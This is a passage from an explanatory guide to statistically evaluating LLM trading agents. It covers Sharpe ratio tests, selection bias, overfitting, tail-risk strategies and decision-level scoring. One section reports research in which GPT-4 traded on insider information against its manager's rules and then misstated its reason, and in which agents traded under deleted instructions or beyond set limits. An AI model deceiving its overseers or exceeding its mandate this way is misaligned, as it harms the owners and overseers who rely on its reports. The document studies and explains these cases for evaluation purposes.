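|---|---|---|
| Independent, bell curve | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Fat tails | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| Serial correlation | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Fat tails and serial correlation | 14.5% | 5.1% |

Their method is a bootstrap with four steps:

1. Cut the record into short blocks of consecutive periods, keeping the two strategies' returns for each period together. The blocks preserve serial correlation, and the pairing preserves shared luck.
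2. Draw blocks at random, with repeats, until they make up a new record of the original length. Do this thousands of times.
3. For each new record, calculate how far its difference in Sharpe ratios lies from the original difference, and divide by a standard error computed from that same record.
4. Find the size that 95% of these values stay below, and use it in place of 1.96 to build the confidence interval. The ratios differ significantly if the interval excludes zero.

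In both of their examples from real funds, the difference in Sharpe ratios was significant at the 5% level under Memmel's version of the test but not under the bootstrap. For two hedge funds with monthly ratios of 1.46 and 1.01 over ten years, the p-value was 1.0% under Memmel's version and 29.4% under the bootstrap. For two mutual funds, the p-values were 3.9% and 9.2%. Their simulations all used 120 returns, so they do not show how well the bootstrap works with 30.

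### The best of many

These tests assume that the tester picked the two agents before seeing the results. A tester who picks the winner afterwards selects for luck as well as skill. If ten unskilled agents with independent returns took the 30-day test, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one would reach the worked case's annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6.

The expected Sharpe ratio of the best of N unskilled agents is the standard error of a single agent's ratio multiplied by the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. In this test the annual standard error is 2.9, and the average maximum of ten draws is 1.54, so the best of ten unskilled agents has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.5.

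| Unskilled agents | Expected best ratio after 30 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of agents. With ten agents, the best agent's annualized Sharpe ratio must then be about 8.8 after 30 days to be significant, instead of 5.9.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

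Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built the effect of selection into their earlier probabilistic Sharpe ratio. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the trials, N, including the ones that failed.
2. Calculate V, the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios.
3. Estimate the ratio that the best trial would have if none had any skill:

   SR<sub>0</sub> = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/N) + γΦ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(Ne))],

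   where Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, e is 2.718 and γ is 0.577, the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The bracket approximates the average maximum of N draws.
4. Calculate the probabilistic Sharpe ratio of the winner with SR<sub>0</sub> as the ratio to exceed. By convention, the result should be at least 95%.

Suppose the agent in the worked case was the best of ten, and V equals the value that chance alone would produce. The bracket is then 1.57 and √V is 0.183 per day, which makes SR<sub>0</sub> 0.287 per day, or 4.6 a year. Accounting for the number of agents tested lowers the probabilistic ratio of 70% to a deflated ratio of about 16%, even though the returns are the same.

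A strategy that someone specified in advance and tested once therefore needs a much less impressive result to be credible than an identical strategy chosen as the best of a hundred. When someone tests a hundred strategies, at least one will usually do well by chance, even if none of them works.

### Counting the trials

The formula needs an accurate count of the candidates, N, which is often hard to establish. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who combines four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. N is 12 if the developer chooses the combination with the best average, but up to 60 if the developer chooses the best single run.

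The expected best Sharpe ratio among ten unskilled agents after 30 days falls from 4.5 if they are independent to 2.0 if every pair has a correlation of 0.8, about what two or three independent agents would produce. But correlation also brings the agents' ratios closer together, which reduces V and so already lowers the threshold. Reducing N to two or three as well would correct for the same correlation twice. Exact copies, however, should count once, like the simulated hedge fund's five identical results in Agent Market Arena.

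Many trials leave no record. A developer may revise a prompt after glancing at a chart, or drop a model after a bad week. Other teams may have tested similar ideas on the same price data without publishing the results.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading and found none that applied a correction for multiple trials, a deflated Sharpe ratio or an estimate of overfitting. FinMem's developers, for example, chose its risk setting by the highest return during the test itself. They also ran five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for this choice. Of the ten eligible studies that used real market prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or more. Xu and colleagues chose the 18 studies by judgement, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, and a missing correction does not prove that a result is false.

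### The probability of backtest overfitting

A common safeguard is to choose the best strategy on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, object that the verdict then depends on which part the tester happened to hold back, and that this method ignores how many strategies the tester tried. Their alternative uses many splits of the same record:

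1. Put the returns in a table with one row per period and one column per strategy, including every strategy tried.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. They suggest 16.
3. Take half of the blocks as the selection set and the other half as the test set. Sixteen blocks allow 12,870 such splits.
4. In each split, find the strategy with the best score in the selection set and look up its rank in the test set.
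5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which that winner ranks in the lower half of the test set.

The probability of overfitting averages 50% for equally unskilled strategies with independent returns, because winning in one half of the data doesn't predict performance in the other. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if this probability exceeds 5%. In one of their examples, it was 74%. Every winner in that example had a positive Sharpe ratio in the selection set, mostly between 1 and 3, but about 78% lost money in the test set.

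A 30-day test with ten agents could use six blocks of five days, which gives 20 splits. Those splits all reuse the same 30 days, so the estimate would be very rough. The method also ignores the order of the blocks, which suits fixed rules better than agents that learn. If a developer improved an agent's prompt in the third week, its returns from the fourth week don't show what it would have done in the first.

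The probability of overfitting is based on how the agents rank against each other, so a low figure does not mean that the winner makes money. The winner may only be consistently less bad than the others.

### A hundred strategies from a language model

Gencay applied both corrections to strategies that language models built from approved building blocks, such as momentum and trading volume. Software logged every strategy the models tried. One experiment used 453 large US stocks, with data from 2017 to 2021 for the search and from 2022 to 2025 for the final test. Another used 39 funds covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, with data from 2007 to 2016 for the search and from 2017 to 2025 for the test. All results include trading costs.

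| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, search period | Sharpe ratio, final test |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks: best of GPT-4.1's search | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Stocks: best of Claude Sonnet 5's search | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| Stocks: buying and holding equal amounts | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Funds: language model's best | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Funds: buying and holding all 39 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Funds: buying and holding the S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 |

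Both stock searches had a budget of 100 candidates. GPT-4.1's best strategy beat buying and holding by a wide margin during the search. But after 102 logged trials, the threshold SR<sub>0</sub> had reached 1.21, and the deflated ratio was 86%, short of 95%. In the final test, the strategy returned 4.7% over four years, compared with 40.8% for buying and holding. The threshold implies that the trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, close to the 0.45 that luck alone would produce among independent strategies over five years.

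The two corrections detected different failures. GPT-4.1's search had only a 1% probability of overfitting, because its winner kept its high rank among candidates that mostly lost money. The language model's search on the funds had an 80% probability of overfitting, calculated before Gencay ran the final test, and its winner lost 21% in that test.

Gencay certified a strategy if the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio in the final test excluded zero. The two buy-and-hold portfolios of funds passed, which is not evidence of skill because they made no trading decisions after buying. No strategy from a language model passed, but some of these rejections are weak evidence against the strategies. GPT-4.1 repeated a shorter search on the stocks five times, and all five winners made money in the final test, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. The standard error over four years is about 0.5, so none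 of them could pass, and neither could buying and holding the same stocks, which had a ratio of 0.60.

The strategy that Gencay allowed to see future prices had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 100%, and its ordinary Sharpe ratio rose to 51.5 in the final test. Seeing future prices gave it a real advantage in the simulation, which would have disappeared only in live trading.

### Reading a live leaderboard

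A live contest avoids that kind of leak but allows another form of selection, because people can check the ranking every day and act when it looks convincing. If someone tests an unskilled agent at the 5% level after each of 30 days and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 28%. In one analysis by Barton and colleagues, the p-value went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data came in, so whether the result was significant at the 5% level depended on the day they looked.

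Xu and colleagues point out that new models join live rankings, developers update old ones and records differ in length. The annualized Sharpe ratio of an agent that joined ten trading days ago has a standard error of about 5, compared with about 2 for one that has traded for 60 days, so newcomers will tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a table sorted by that ratio.

The organisers can fix the closing date, the main score and the list of entrants before the contest starts. Someone who wants to check the results continuously needs a test designed for that, such as the stronger version of Foster, Stine and Young's test, which requires a 20-fold gain.

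The most direct way to test a ranking is to check whether it predicts the next one. Barton and colleagues compared their agents' ranks in one period with those in the next and found a correlation of 0.018, so choosing the earlier winners would have been no better than choosing at random.

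## Strategies that look good until a rare loss

An agent with a bad policy can do well in one short test after another if it makes small gains on most days and a very large loss on a rare day.

Suppose a strategy gains 0.1% on 99.5% of days and loses 25% on the rest, with each day independent of the others. Its expected daily return is

0.995 × 0.1% − 0.005 × 25% = −0.0255%,

or about −6.4% a year. With compounding, the account shrinks by about 11% a year in the long run. The table shows what a tester would see in 30 trading days if cash earns nothing.

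| Large losses in the window | Chance | Return | Maximum drawdown | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | +3.0% | 0% | Unbounded |
| One | 13% | −22.8% | 25% | −2.5 |
| Two or more | 1% | −42% or worse | 42% or more | −3.9 or lower |

In 86% of windows (0.995<sup>30</sup>), the account gains every day. The volatility is then zero, so the Sharpe ratio has no upper limit. Real gains would vary a little, and if their standard deviation were 0.05%, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 32 and the t-statistic about 11.

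A short test without a large loss is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a tester initially considered this strategy as likely as a harmless one that gains 0.1% every day, 30 days of gains would lower the probability of the dangerous strategy only from 50% to 46%. The strategy breaks even when the daily chance of the large loss is about 0.4%. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that, the tester would need about 750 consecutive trading days without one, or three years. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) shows that if an event has a 5% chance of happening in any year, estimating that chance with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data.

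### Selling insurance against crashes

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a set date. The buyer pays the seller upfront for this right. The seller keeps the payment and owes nothing if the asset's price stays above the strike, but has to pay the difference if the price falls below it. Selling puts with a strike well below the current price is therefore a way of selling insurance against a crash.

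Lo illustrates the danger with an invented hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners. It starts with $10 million and regularly sells S&P 500 puts that expire within three months and have strikes about 7% below the index. Lo calculated its results from actual prices between January 1992 and December 1999.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
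| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Final value of $1 | $27.20 | $3.67 |

The fund makes no forecasts. It lost 32% over August and September 1998, when Russia's debt default disrupted markets, but its two best months followed, and it finished the year up 87%.

Even these eight years did not include the kind of crash the fund was insuring against, such as the one on 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in one day. The fund's first trade was to sell 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 while the index stood at 387. A 20% fall would have taken the index to about 310, and the fund would have lost about $10.5 million, more than all its capital, even after counting the $1.1 million it had received for the puts.

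Selling insurance can be a sound business. Lo points out that reinsurers knowingly take on this kind of risk, after estimating the probabilities and setting aside enough capital. A trading agent that takes such a risk is making a bad decision if it is paid too little for the risk or if its owner has not agreed to it. The returns before a crash cannot show whether either is the case.

An agent can take the same risk without trading options. Lo's second invented fund trades ordinary shares. In one stock, it held 7,057 shares at a price of $40, raised this to 33,013 when the price fell to $36.50, and cut it to 5,843 when the price recovered to $39.88. Buying more as the price falls reproduces the position of someone who has sold a put. An investor who saw every trade might think the fund was buying bargains. A language model that keeps "buying the dip" could build up this risk even if selling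 puts was never part of its plan.

### Doubling after losses

Doubling the stake after each loss has a similar effect. Suppose an agent with $10,000 bets $100 on a trade that is equally likely to win or lose the amount staked. It doubles the stake after each loss and stops at the first win or after six losses in a row. A win at any point recovers the earlier losses and leaves a profit of $100. Six losses in a row cost $6,300 and happen on average once in 64 attempts, so the average profit is zero before trading costs.

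If the agent completes one attempt a day, it has a 62% chance of gaining $100 on all 30 days. In that case, the account grows by 30% and its daily values show no drawdown. More frequent readings would expose the risk sooner, because about one day in 16 starts with four losses, which put the account down $1,500 before it recovers or falls further.

### The highest Sharpe ratio without skill

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which strategy gives the highest expected Sharpe ratio to a manager who cannot forecast. For each possible state of the market, the best return above cash is

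x = x̄ + γ(1 − p̂/p),

where x̄ is the strategy's average return above cash, γ is a positive constant, p is the state's probability and p̂ is the price today of a contract that pays $1 if that state occurs, ignoring interest. The strategy therefore loses most in the states against which insurance is most expensive for its probability, such as crashes.

With ordinary options, the manager sells puts and also sells calls, which give the buyer the right to purchase an asset at a fixed price. Selling calls gives up the largest gains, which helps raise the Sharpe ratio because the ratio counts an unusually good month as volatility. Goetzmann and colleagues imagine a fund whose analysts always know which half of the large companies in each industry will do better over the next year. The fund buys the better half and shorts the worse half. It would have made money every year from 1981 to 1999, but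 with a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26.

They also found that a manager who can adjust the strategy over time can raise the expected Sharpe ratio without any skill by using more leverage after a poor start. This is a milder form of doubling after losses.

Goetzmann and colleagues give the example of Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. Its record seems to have come partly from selling puts on US stock indices. According to a newspaper report they cite, its manager described making 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and losing money only if the stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly $43 million.

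### Imitating a skilled manager

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) prove that an unskilled manager can, with high probability, copy a skilled manager's record. They assume that the unskilled manager's expected return relative to the benchmark is zero in every period, whatever happened before, and that this manager can sell options at a price equal to their expected payout.

Suppose the manager has an amount w and wants to multiply it by x in one period, relative to the benchmark. The simplest benchmark is cash that earns nothing.

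1. The manager sells c options. Each pays $1 with probability 1 − 1/x, so its fair price is 1 − 1/x dollars.
2. To be able to pay every buyer, the manager needs w + c(1 − 1/x) = c, which gives c = xw.
3. With probability 1/x, the options expire worthless and the manager has xw. Otherwise the buyers take everything.

By repeating this over T periods, a manager can produce any chosen series of gains x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub> with probability 1/(x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>…x<sub>T</sub>), without knowing how a skilled manager would earn them. The table gives the chance that the imitation survives.

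| Extra return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reporting does not make an agent without skill easier to detect, because a series of smaller gains over shorter periods has the same overall chance of success as one larger gain over the whole period. Over 30 days, such an agent could have a 94% chance (1/1.002<sup>30</sup>) of gaining 0.2% every day, which is the average in the worked case. If it did, it would have no drawdown and an unbounded Sharpe ratio.

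The imitator's chance of achieving a k-fold gain is 1/k, which equals the limit in Foster, Stine and Young's test for alpha. A tester who uses only returns and can't rule out such strategies in advance must therefore either accept many imitators or require enormous gains.

Most tests of trading agents do not offer options, but leverage can produce the same odds. Suppose an agent puts its whole account into bitcoin at 10-fold leverage, plans to sell after a 1% rise and sets no loss limit. A 1% rise would add 10% to the account, and a 10% fall would wipe it out. If the price has no tendency to rise or fall, the agent reaches its target before being wiped out 10 times out of 11, before trading costs. Any fair bet that either gains 10% or loses everything has the same odds. LiveTradeBench blocks this strategy by banning borrowing, but an agent can still take a similar risk by buying more as prices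 fall.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, are mainly concerned with managers' pay. In their example, a manager fakes a return of about 10% a year above the benchmark on a $100 million fund. Under a common fee structure, this manager can expect more than $19 million in fees over five years and has a 59% chance of never being found out. A large enough penalty for losses would deter the manager, but also skilled managers, who could earn more by investing the required deposit themselves. Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate the skilled from the unskilled. Investors also need to see the managers' positions and strategies.

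Foster and Young note that managers may follow such strategies without realising it, and their investors lose just as much as they would with a dishonest manager.

### A manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch later designed a score that a manager cannot expect to raise without information or skill. They published it in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). In the notation used so far, the formula that Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives is

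Θ = {1 / [(1 − ρ)Δt]} × ln{(1/n) Σ [(1 + r<sub>t</sub>) / (1 + c<sub>t</sub>)]<sup>1−ρ</sup>},

where n is the number of returns, Δt is the time between them in years (1/252 for daily returns) and ρ is the owner's aversion to risk, usually between 2 and 4. The result, Θ, is a steady annual return above cash that such an owner would value as highly as the agent's actual record.

With ρ = 3, the formula raises each day's growth factor to the power −2. In the first example, a gain of 0.1% becomes 0.998 and a loss of 25% becomes 1.78. Their average, weighted by long-run frequency, is 1.0019. Taking the logarithm, dividing by −2 and multiplying by 252 gives a score of −24% a year.

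The measure removes several ways of improving a score without skill:

- **Selling rare risks.** Large losses count for much more than small gains. Over enough data, they outweigh the income from selling underpriced insurance.
- **Adding leverage.** A bigger bet increases the penalty for losses as well as the return, whereas it leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged.
- **Reacting to the score so far.** Each day adds its own term to the sum, regardless of earlier days. An agent therefore gains nothing by moving to cash after a lucky start to protect its score, or by raising its bets after a bad one.
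- **Smoothing.** Some funds spread a reported loss over several months, which lowers their measured volatility. Rácz explains that this does not improve the manipulation-proof measure.

But the formula can only use losses that have happened. In a 30-day window without a large loss, the first example scores +25% a year at any level of risk aversion. A window with one large loss scores about −299%. The average over many windows is about −23%, but a tester who sees only one window has an 86% chance of seeing +25%.

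Eight years of data may not be enough either. Rácz approximates the manipulation-proof performance measure using only the average return and the variance. With ρ = 3, the result is about 35% a year for Capital Decimation Partners and about 11% for the S&P 500. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* reports in its abstract that the penalty for extreme losses is small when volatility or ρ is low.

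A related measure, the doubt ratio, flags records that look too smooth. It is approximately 2m/s² + 1, where m is the average return above cash and s is the standard deviation of returns. Rácz describes a study of 1,710 hedge funds in which 34 had a ratio above 150, and other statistical checks also flagged 27 of those. The worked case has a doubt ratio of 11. The first example's ratio is about 8,000 if its daily gains have a standard deviation of 0.05%, so the check would flag it before the first loss. But Capital Decimation Partners would pass, with a ratio of about 20.

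### Liquidations in a fleet of agents

In DXRG's fleet, a few trades caused most of the losses. When a leveraged position has lost nearly all its collateral, the exchange forcibly closes it, which is called liquidation. Barton and colleagues counted 205 liquidations among the 6,400 closed positions in their main dataset. These 3.2% of positions caused 74% of the gross losses (losses before subtracting any gains).

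If each position had an independent 3.2% chance of liquidation, a sample of 30 would contain no liquidations about 38% of the time (0.968<sup>30</sup>). However, liquidations were concentrated among agents that followed recent price trends and had the highest setting for trading frequency. These agents held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations.

| Positions | Share liquidated | Chance of none in 30 |
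|---|---|---|
| Trend followers at the highest frequency setting | 18% | 0.2% |
| All others | 1.4% | 66% |
| All positions, if independent | 3.2% | 38% |

A test usually covers one agent with one group of settings. If all 30 positions come from the same group, the average chance of seeing no liquidations is about 59% rather than 38%. Positions opened on the same day also share the market's moves, which further raises the chance of seeing none. If the 30 positions were only as informative as ten independent ones, an agent with the fleet's average risk would have no liquidations about 72% of the time.

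The agents did not adjust their leverage to how volatile the asset was. Barton and colleagues divided the positions into six groups by the asset's recent volatility, and the median leverage was five times in every group. The share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% in the least volatile group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

Asking the model to consider the risk did not solve the problem. Agents that stated how far the price was from liquidation before trading had a liquidation rate of 5.8%, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think agents stated the distance mainly when they intended an aggressive trade.

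Automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, though the average position would still have lost money. About 60% of the improvement would have come from avoiding liquidations.

Most of these accounts were simulated, and the simulator liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. With real money, the agents would probably have been liquidated more often.

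### Tuning an agent to the score

A developer can choose such a strategy unintentionally. Suppose the developer compares the first example with nine agents that have no hidden risk of a rare large loss, and keeps the one with the highest 30-day Sharpe ratio. The developer will keep the dangerous strategy about 86% of the time, and at least as often when choosing by smallest drawdown instead.

Testing over more windows does not necessarily correct the mistake. If the first example's daily gains vary by 0.05%, its Sharpe ratio averages about 27 over an unlimited number of separate 30-day windows, because the windows with a ratio of −2.5 are too rare to pull the average far below the usual 32. Its maximum drawdown averages only about 3.7%. A developer who tuned an agent to either average would favour this strategy, although it loses money. A developer who tuned to average return would eventually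 reject it, because it returns −0.8% per window on average.

A short test can also make a good strategy look bad. An agent that *buys* the insurance in the first example loses 0.1% on most days, gains 25% on the rest, and has a positive expected return. In 86% of windows it loses money every day, so a developer would probably discard it. Barton and colleagues warn that retuning agents on early results penalises strategies designed for rare events.

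Some developers now use reinforcement learning to tune language models directly on trading rewards, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several such systems. Developers can also select for high scores by hand, as FinMem's did when they chose the risk setting with the highest return in the test.

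These cases show that developers tune agents to financial scores, but not that the tuning has produced agents that sell crash risk. DXRG's liquidations are not evidence that it has, because their concentration followed settings users had chosen.

### Profits from broken rules

An agent can also improve all three scores by making a trade that breaks a rule. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio for a company under pressure to improve its results. GPT-4's manager had made clear that trading on inside information was unacceptable. But when GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger, it bought the shares in most trials, and it then usually gave the manager a different reason for the trade.

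GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers designed the situation to tempt it, so the experiment does not show how often current agents would do this. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used a version of the same scenario in which Llama 3.3 70B also hid its insider trading. They could usually detect the deception from the model's internal activity, which a record of returns does not contain.

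An agent can also depart from its mandate without deceiving anyone. Barton and colleagues found that one agent in their 2026 fleet had opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions its owner had deleted, and was still citing them three weeks later. Other agents traded far more often than their owners' frequency settings allowed, because the written strategies called for it. Any profits from these trades would look the same in the account as profits from permitted trades.

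To find such breaches, a tester needs a record of what the agent read, which rules applied and what it ordered. Ren and colleagues rank records from an exchange or broker above the system's internal logs, and those logs above the agent's explanation. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

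## Scoring the decisions themselves

Even an incomplete record of an agent's prompts and orders contains evidence about the agent's decisions that its account value does not. A tester can compare each order with others the agent could have placed at the same moment, which removes some of the luck from the result. Other checks, such as whether an order kept to a loss limit, do not depend on the result.

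### Random substitution

Suppose an agent buys shares in a chipmaker and they rise 6% in a week. The choice looks good unless most technology stocks rose just as much. A tester can check this by replacing the chipmaker with a random stock from the same sector, keeping the day and direction of the trade, and repeating this many times. If the agent's stock did better than 70% of the replacements, the decision ranks at the 70th percentile. Unskilled decisions rank at the 50th percentile on average. The comparison removes market and sector moves because they affect the agent's stock and its replacements alike.

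Wang did this for 9,101 buys and sells in 91 runs, comparing each run with 1,000 random versions and measuring returns over five trading days. On average, a run's decisions ranked at the 54th percentile. Chance would typically move that average by about 3 points if the runs were independent, and by more when runs on the same market path share luck, so 54 is not evidence of skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, and chance would put four or five in each group. Wang also compared each run's return with those of versions that kept its daily portfolio weights but held different stocks. The runs ranked at the 48th percentile on average.

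The stocks the agents sold beat an S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five days, which Wang takes as a sign that the agents sold too early. But the stocks they bought also beat the fund, by 0.18%, and after 20 days the two groups were almost level (0.94% ahead of the fund for those sold and 1.01% for those bought). Wang's list contains today's largest companies, and a portfolio split equally among them beat the fund by roughly 0.2% every five days over the three periods. An agent that sold stocks at random would therefore have made much of the same apparent mistake. Random substitution avoids this problem because the replacements come from the same list.

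The method cannot score anything it holds fixed, such as the day, the sector or the size of the position. An agent whose only skill was moving into cash before a fall would still average 50. The method also needs many possible replacements, and in the worked case each asset has only one. Even if the tester could remove everything the two assets have in common, the number of independent bets would rise from 24 to at most 30, which would raise the expected t-statistic of an agent with good skill only from 0.25 to 0.27.

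The random versions must also preserve any links between the agent's trades. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) studied a policy that combined daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. It bought 72 equal lots across 17 stocks and had an alpha of 51% a year against the Nasdaq-100 index. When Zhang replaced the stock in each lot separately with a random one, only one random portfolio in 1,000 did as well. When every lot of a given stock got the same random replacement, one in 100 did. The second test is fairer because Micron and AMD together earned slightly more than the policy's whole profit, so the policy had made far fewer than 72 independent bets.

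Zhang had developed the rules on the same data, so even the one-in-100 figure overstates the evidence for the policy. On the 22 lots bought after the rules were final, 28% of the random portfolios did as well as the policy. Its sales were not impressive either. Of the stocks it sold, 58.5% fell over the next 20 days, compared with 51.4% of stocks picked at random on the same dates. Random picks matched the policy 16% of the time.

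### Replay and regret

Two agents that start with the same account soon hold different positions and face different choices. Replay avoids this by giving every model the same recorded situations. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models 416 situations that their fleet had recorded over seven days.

They scored each decision by its *regret*, the result of the best available action minus the result of the action chosen. In the takeover example, buying at $47 gains $3 a share if the deal closes (a 90% chance) and loses $12 a share if the regulator blocks it.

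| Choice | Regret if the deal closes | Regret if the regulator blocks it | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at $47 | $0 | $12 | $1.20 |
| Do not buy | $3 | $0 | $2.70 |

Buying is the better decision and has the lower average regret, but its regret is not zero because nobody could know in advance what the regulator would do. The two choices differ in average regret by $1.50, which equals the expected profit from buying. Whenever two agents face the same situation, the best result in hindsight is the same for both, so the difference in their regret equals the difference in their results. The comparison is more precise because the agents face the same situations, not because it measures regret.

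The three models had average regrets of 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, a gap of about one basis point, with overlapping intervals. The level of about 2.6% mostly reflects how much a trader with perfect foresight could have made, so it is weak evidence of whether the models chose badly. The models differed far more in how often they repeated a choice and in price. The whole replay cost $8.25 with one Qwen model and $203.61 with Claude.

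Equal regret does not mean the models were equally skilled. In a version that required a trade, their choices ranked between the 48.6th and 50.8th percentiles of the available options, so all three did about as well as chance.

Replay has other limits. Situations from the same seven days reflect the same market moves, so 416 of them may not be enough to reveal a modest difference. Barton and colleagues also capped extreme regrets, which makes the average steadier but can hide an agent's rare large losses. A model in a replay never has to deal with the results of its own earlier trades, and it may have to manage a losing position it would not have opened. Barton and colleagues accept that a replay cannot show an agent is profitable.

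### Scoring forecasts

If an agent states a probability with each trade, a tester can check its forecasts separately from its position sizes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − o<sub>i</sub>)².

Suppose an agent makes ten trades and states the chance that each will make money. To calculate the agent's calibration error, the tester groups forecasts with similar probabilities, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of trades that made money, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A lower calibration error is better.

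| Stated probability | Trades | Profitable | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 20 points | 1.40 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 0 points | 1.20 |

The Brier score is 2.60/10 = 0.26, and the calibration error is 0.10. Stating 50% every time would have scored a slightly better 0.25, so the agent's overconfidence outweighed the benefit of being right six times out of ten. If it had stated 60% for all ten trades, its calibration error would have been zero, but its forecasts would not have distinguished one trade from another.

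If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score for one forecast is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is smallest when the agent states its honest estimate, which is why forecasters favour this score. The second term is luck that no forecaster can remove, and it makes a small edge hard to detect. An agent that correctly states 55% instead of 50% improves its expected score by only 0.0025, and it takes about 1,600 independent forecasts for that improvement to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

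Severe overconfidence shows up much sooner. If the agent in the worked case stated 85% for each of its 24 independent bets and won only 12, the tester could be confident that the probabilities were wrong. If 85% were accurate, a result that bad would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

The agents in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark attached a confidence to every order, and their calibration errors ranged from 0.246 to 0.425. An agent that stated 85% confidence and was right half the time would have an error of 0.35. Across the ten models, calibration error had almost no correlation with return or selection alpha. The worst-calibrated model, Doubao-Seed-2.0, had the highest Sharpe ratio and the smallest drawdown. Ren and colleagues describe a test on prediction markets in which every model was overconfident and extra reasoning made calibration worse. They note that nobody has tested whether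 overconfident agents lose money by taking positions that are too large.

A probability also needs a defined event before it can be scored. Zhu and colleagues scored confidence as the chance that the order would make money over the next period, but their prompt asked only for a number between 0 and 1, so an agent planning to hold a stock for a month may have meant something else. Claude's confidence of 0.72 in its bitcoin purchase is also ambiguous, since it could refer to reaching the target, making any profit, or something vaguer.

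Testers should also compare accuracy with how often prices rise. In Zhang's data, Claude's calls, nearly all of them to buy, were right 48.1% of the time in calm markets and 62.8% after a fall. Stocks rose 53.2% of the time in calm markets and 61.9% after a fall, so the improvement came from the market. Agreement between models added little information, because when all three made a call on the same stock, their errors had an average correlation of 0.96, which makes three votes worth about 1.03 independent ones.

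### Why scores per call and per portfolio disagree

Even an accurate forecast can have little effect on the account. Zhang scored the combined policy in two ways. The per-call score weighted every call equally, crediting a buy with the stock's return over the next 20 days and a sell with the opposite of that return. The portfolio score was the daily return on the money invested.

| | Per call | Per portfolio |
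|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.69 | 1.63 |
| Alpha | +4.9% per 20 days | +51% per year |
| 95% interval for alpha | −0.8% to +6.1% | +1% to +100% |

The policy looks cautious when its calls are scored individually but aggressive when its whole portfolio is measured. This is because per-call scoring treats every sale as a bet against the stock, but the policy only sold shares it owned. Suppose it holds five equal lots of a stock and sells one, and the price then falls by 10%. The sale scores +10%, while the account loses 10% on the four remaining lots. About four in ten of the policy's scored calls were sales, which lowered its measured beta without making the money still invested any safer.

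Scoring each call also weights the stocks differently from scoring the whole portfolio. Micron and AMD were two of 17 stocks, but they earned so much that without them the portfolio's alpha was −8% a year. Scoring each call is better for judging forecasts, while scoring the portfolio is better for judging what the owner earned on the money at risk.

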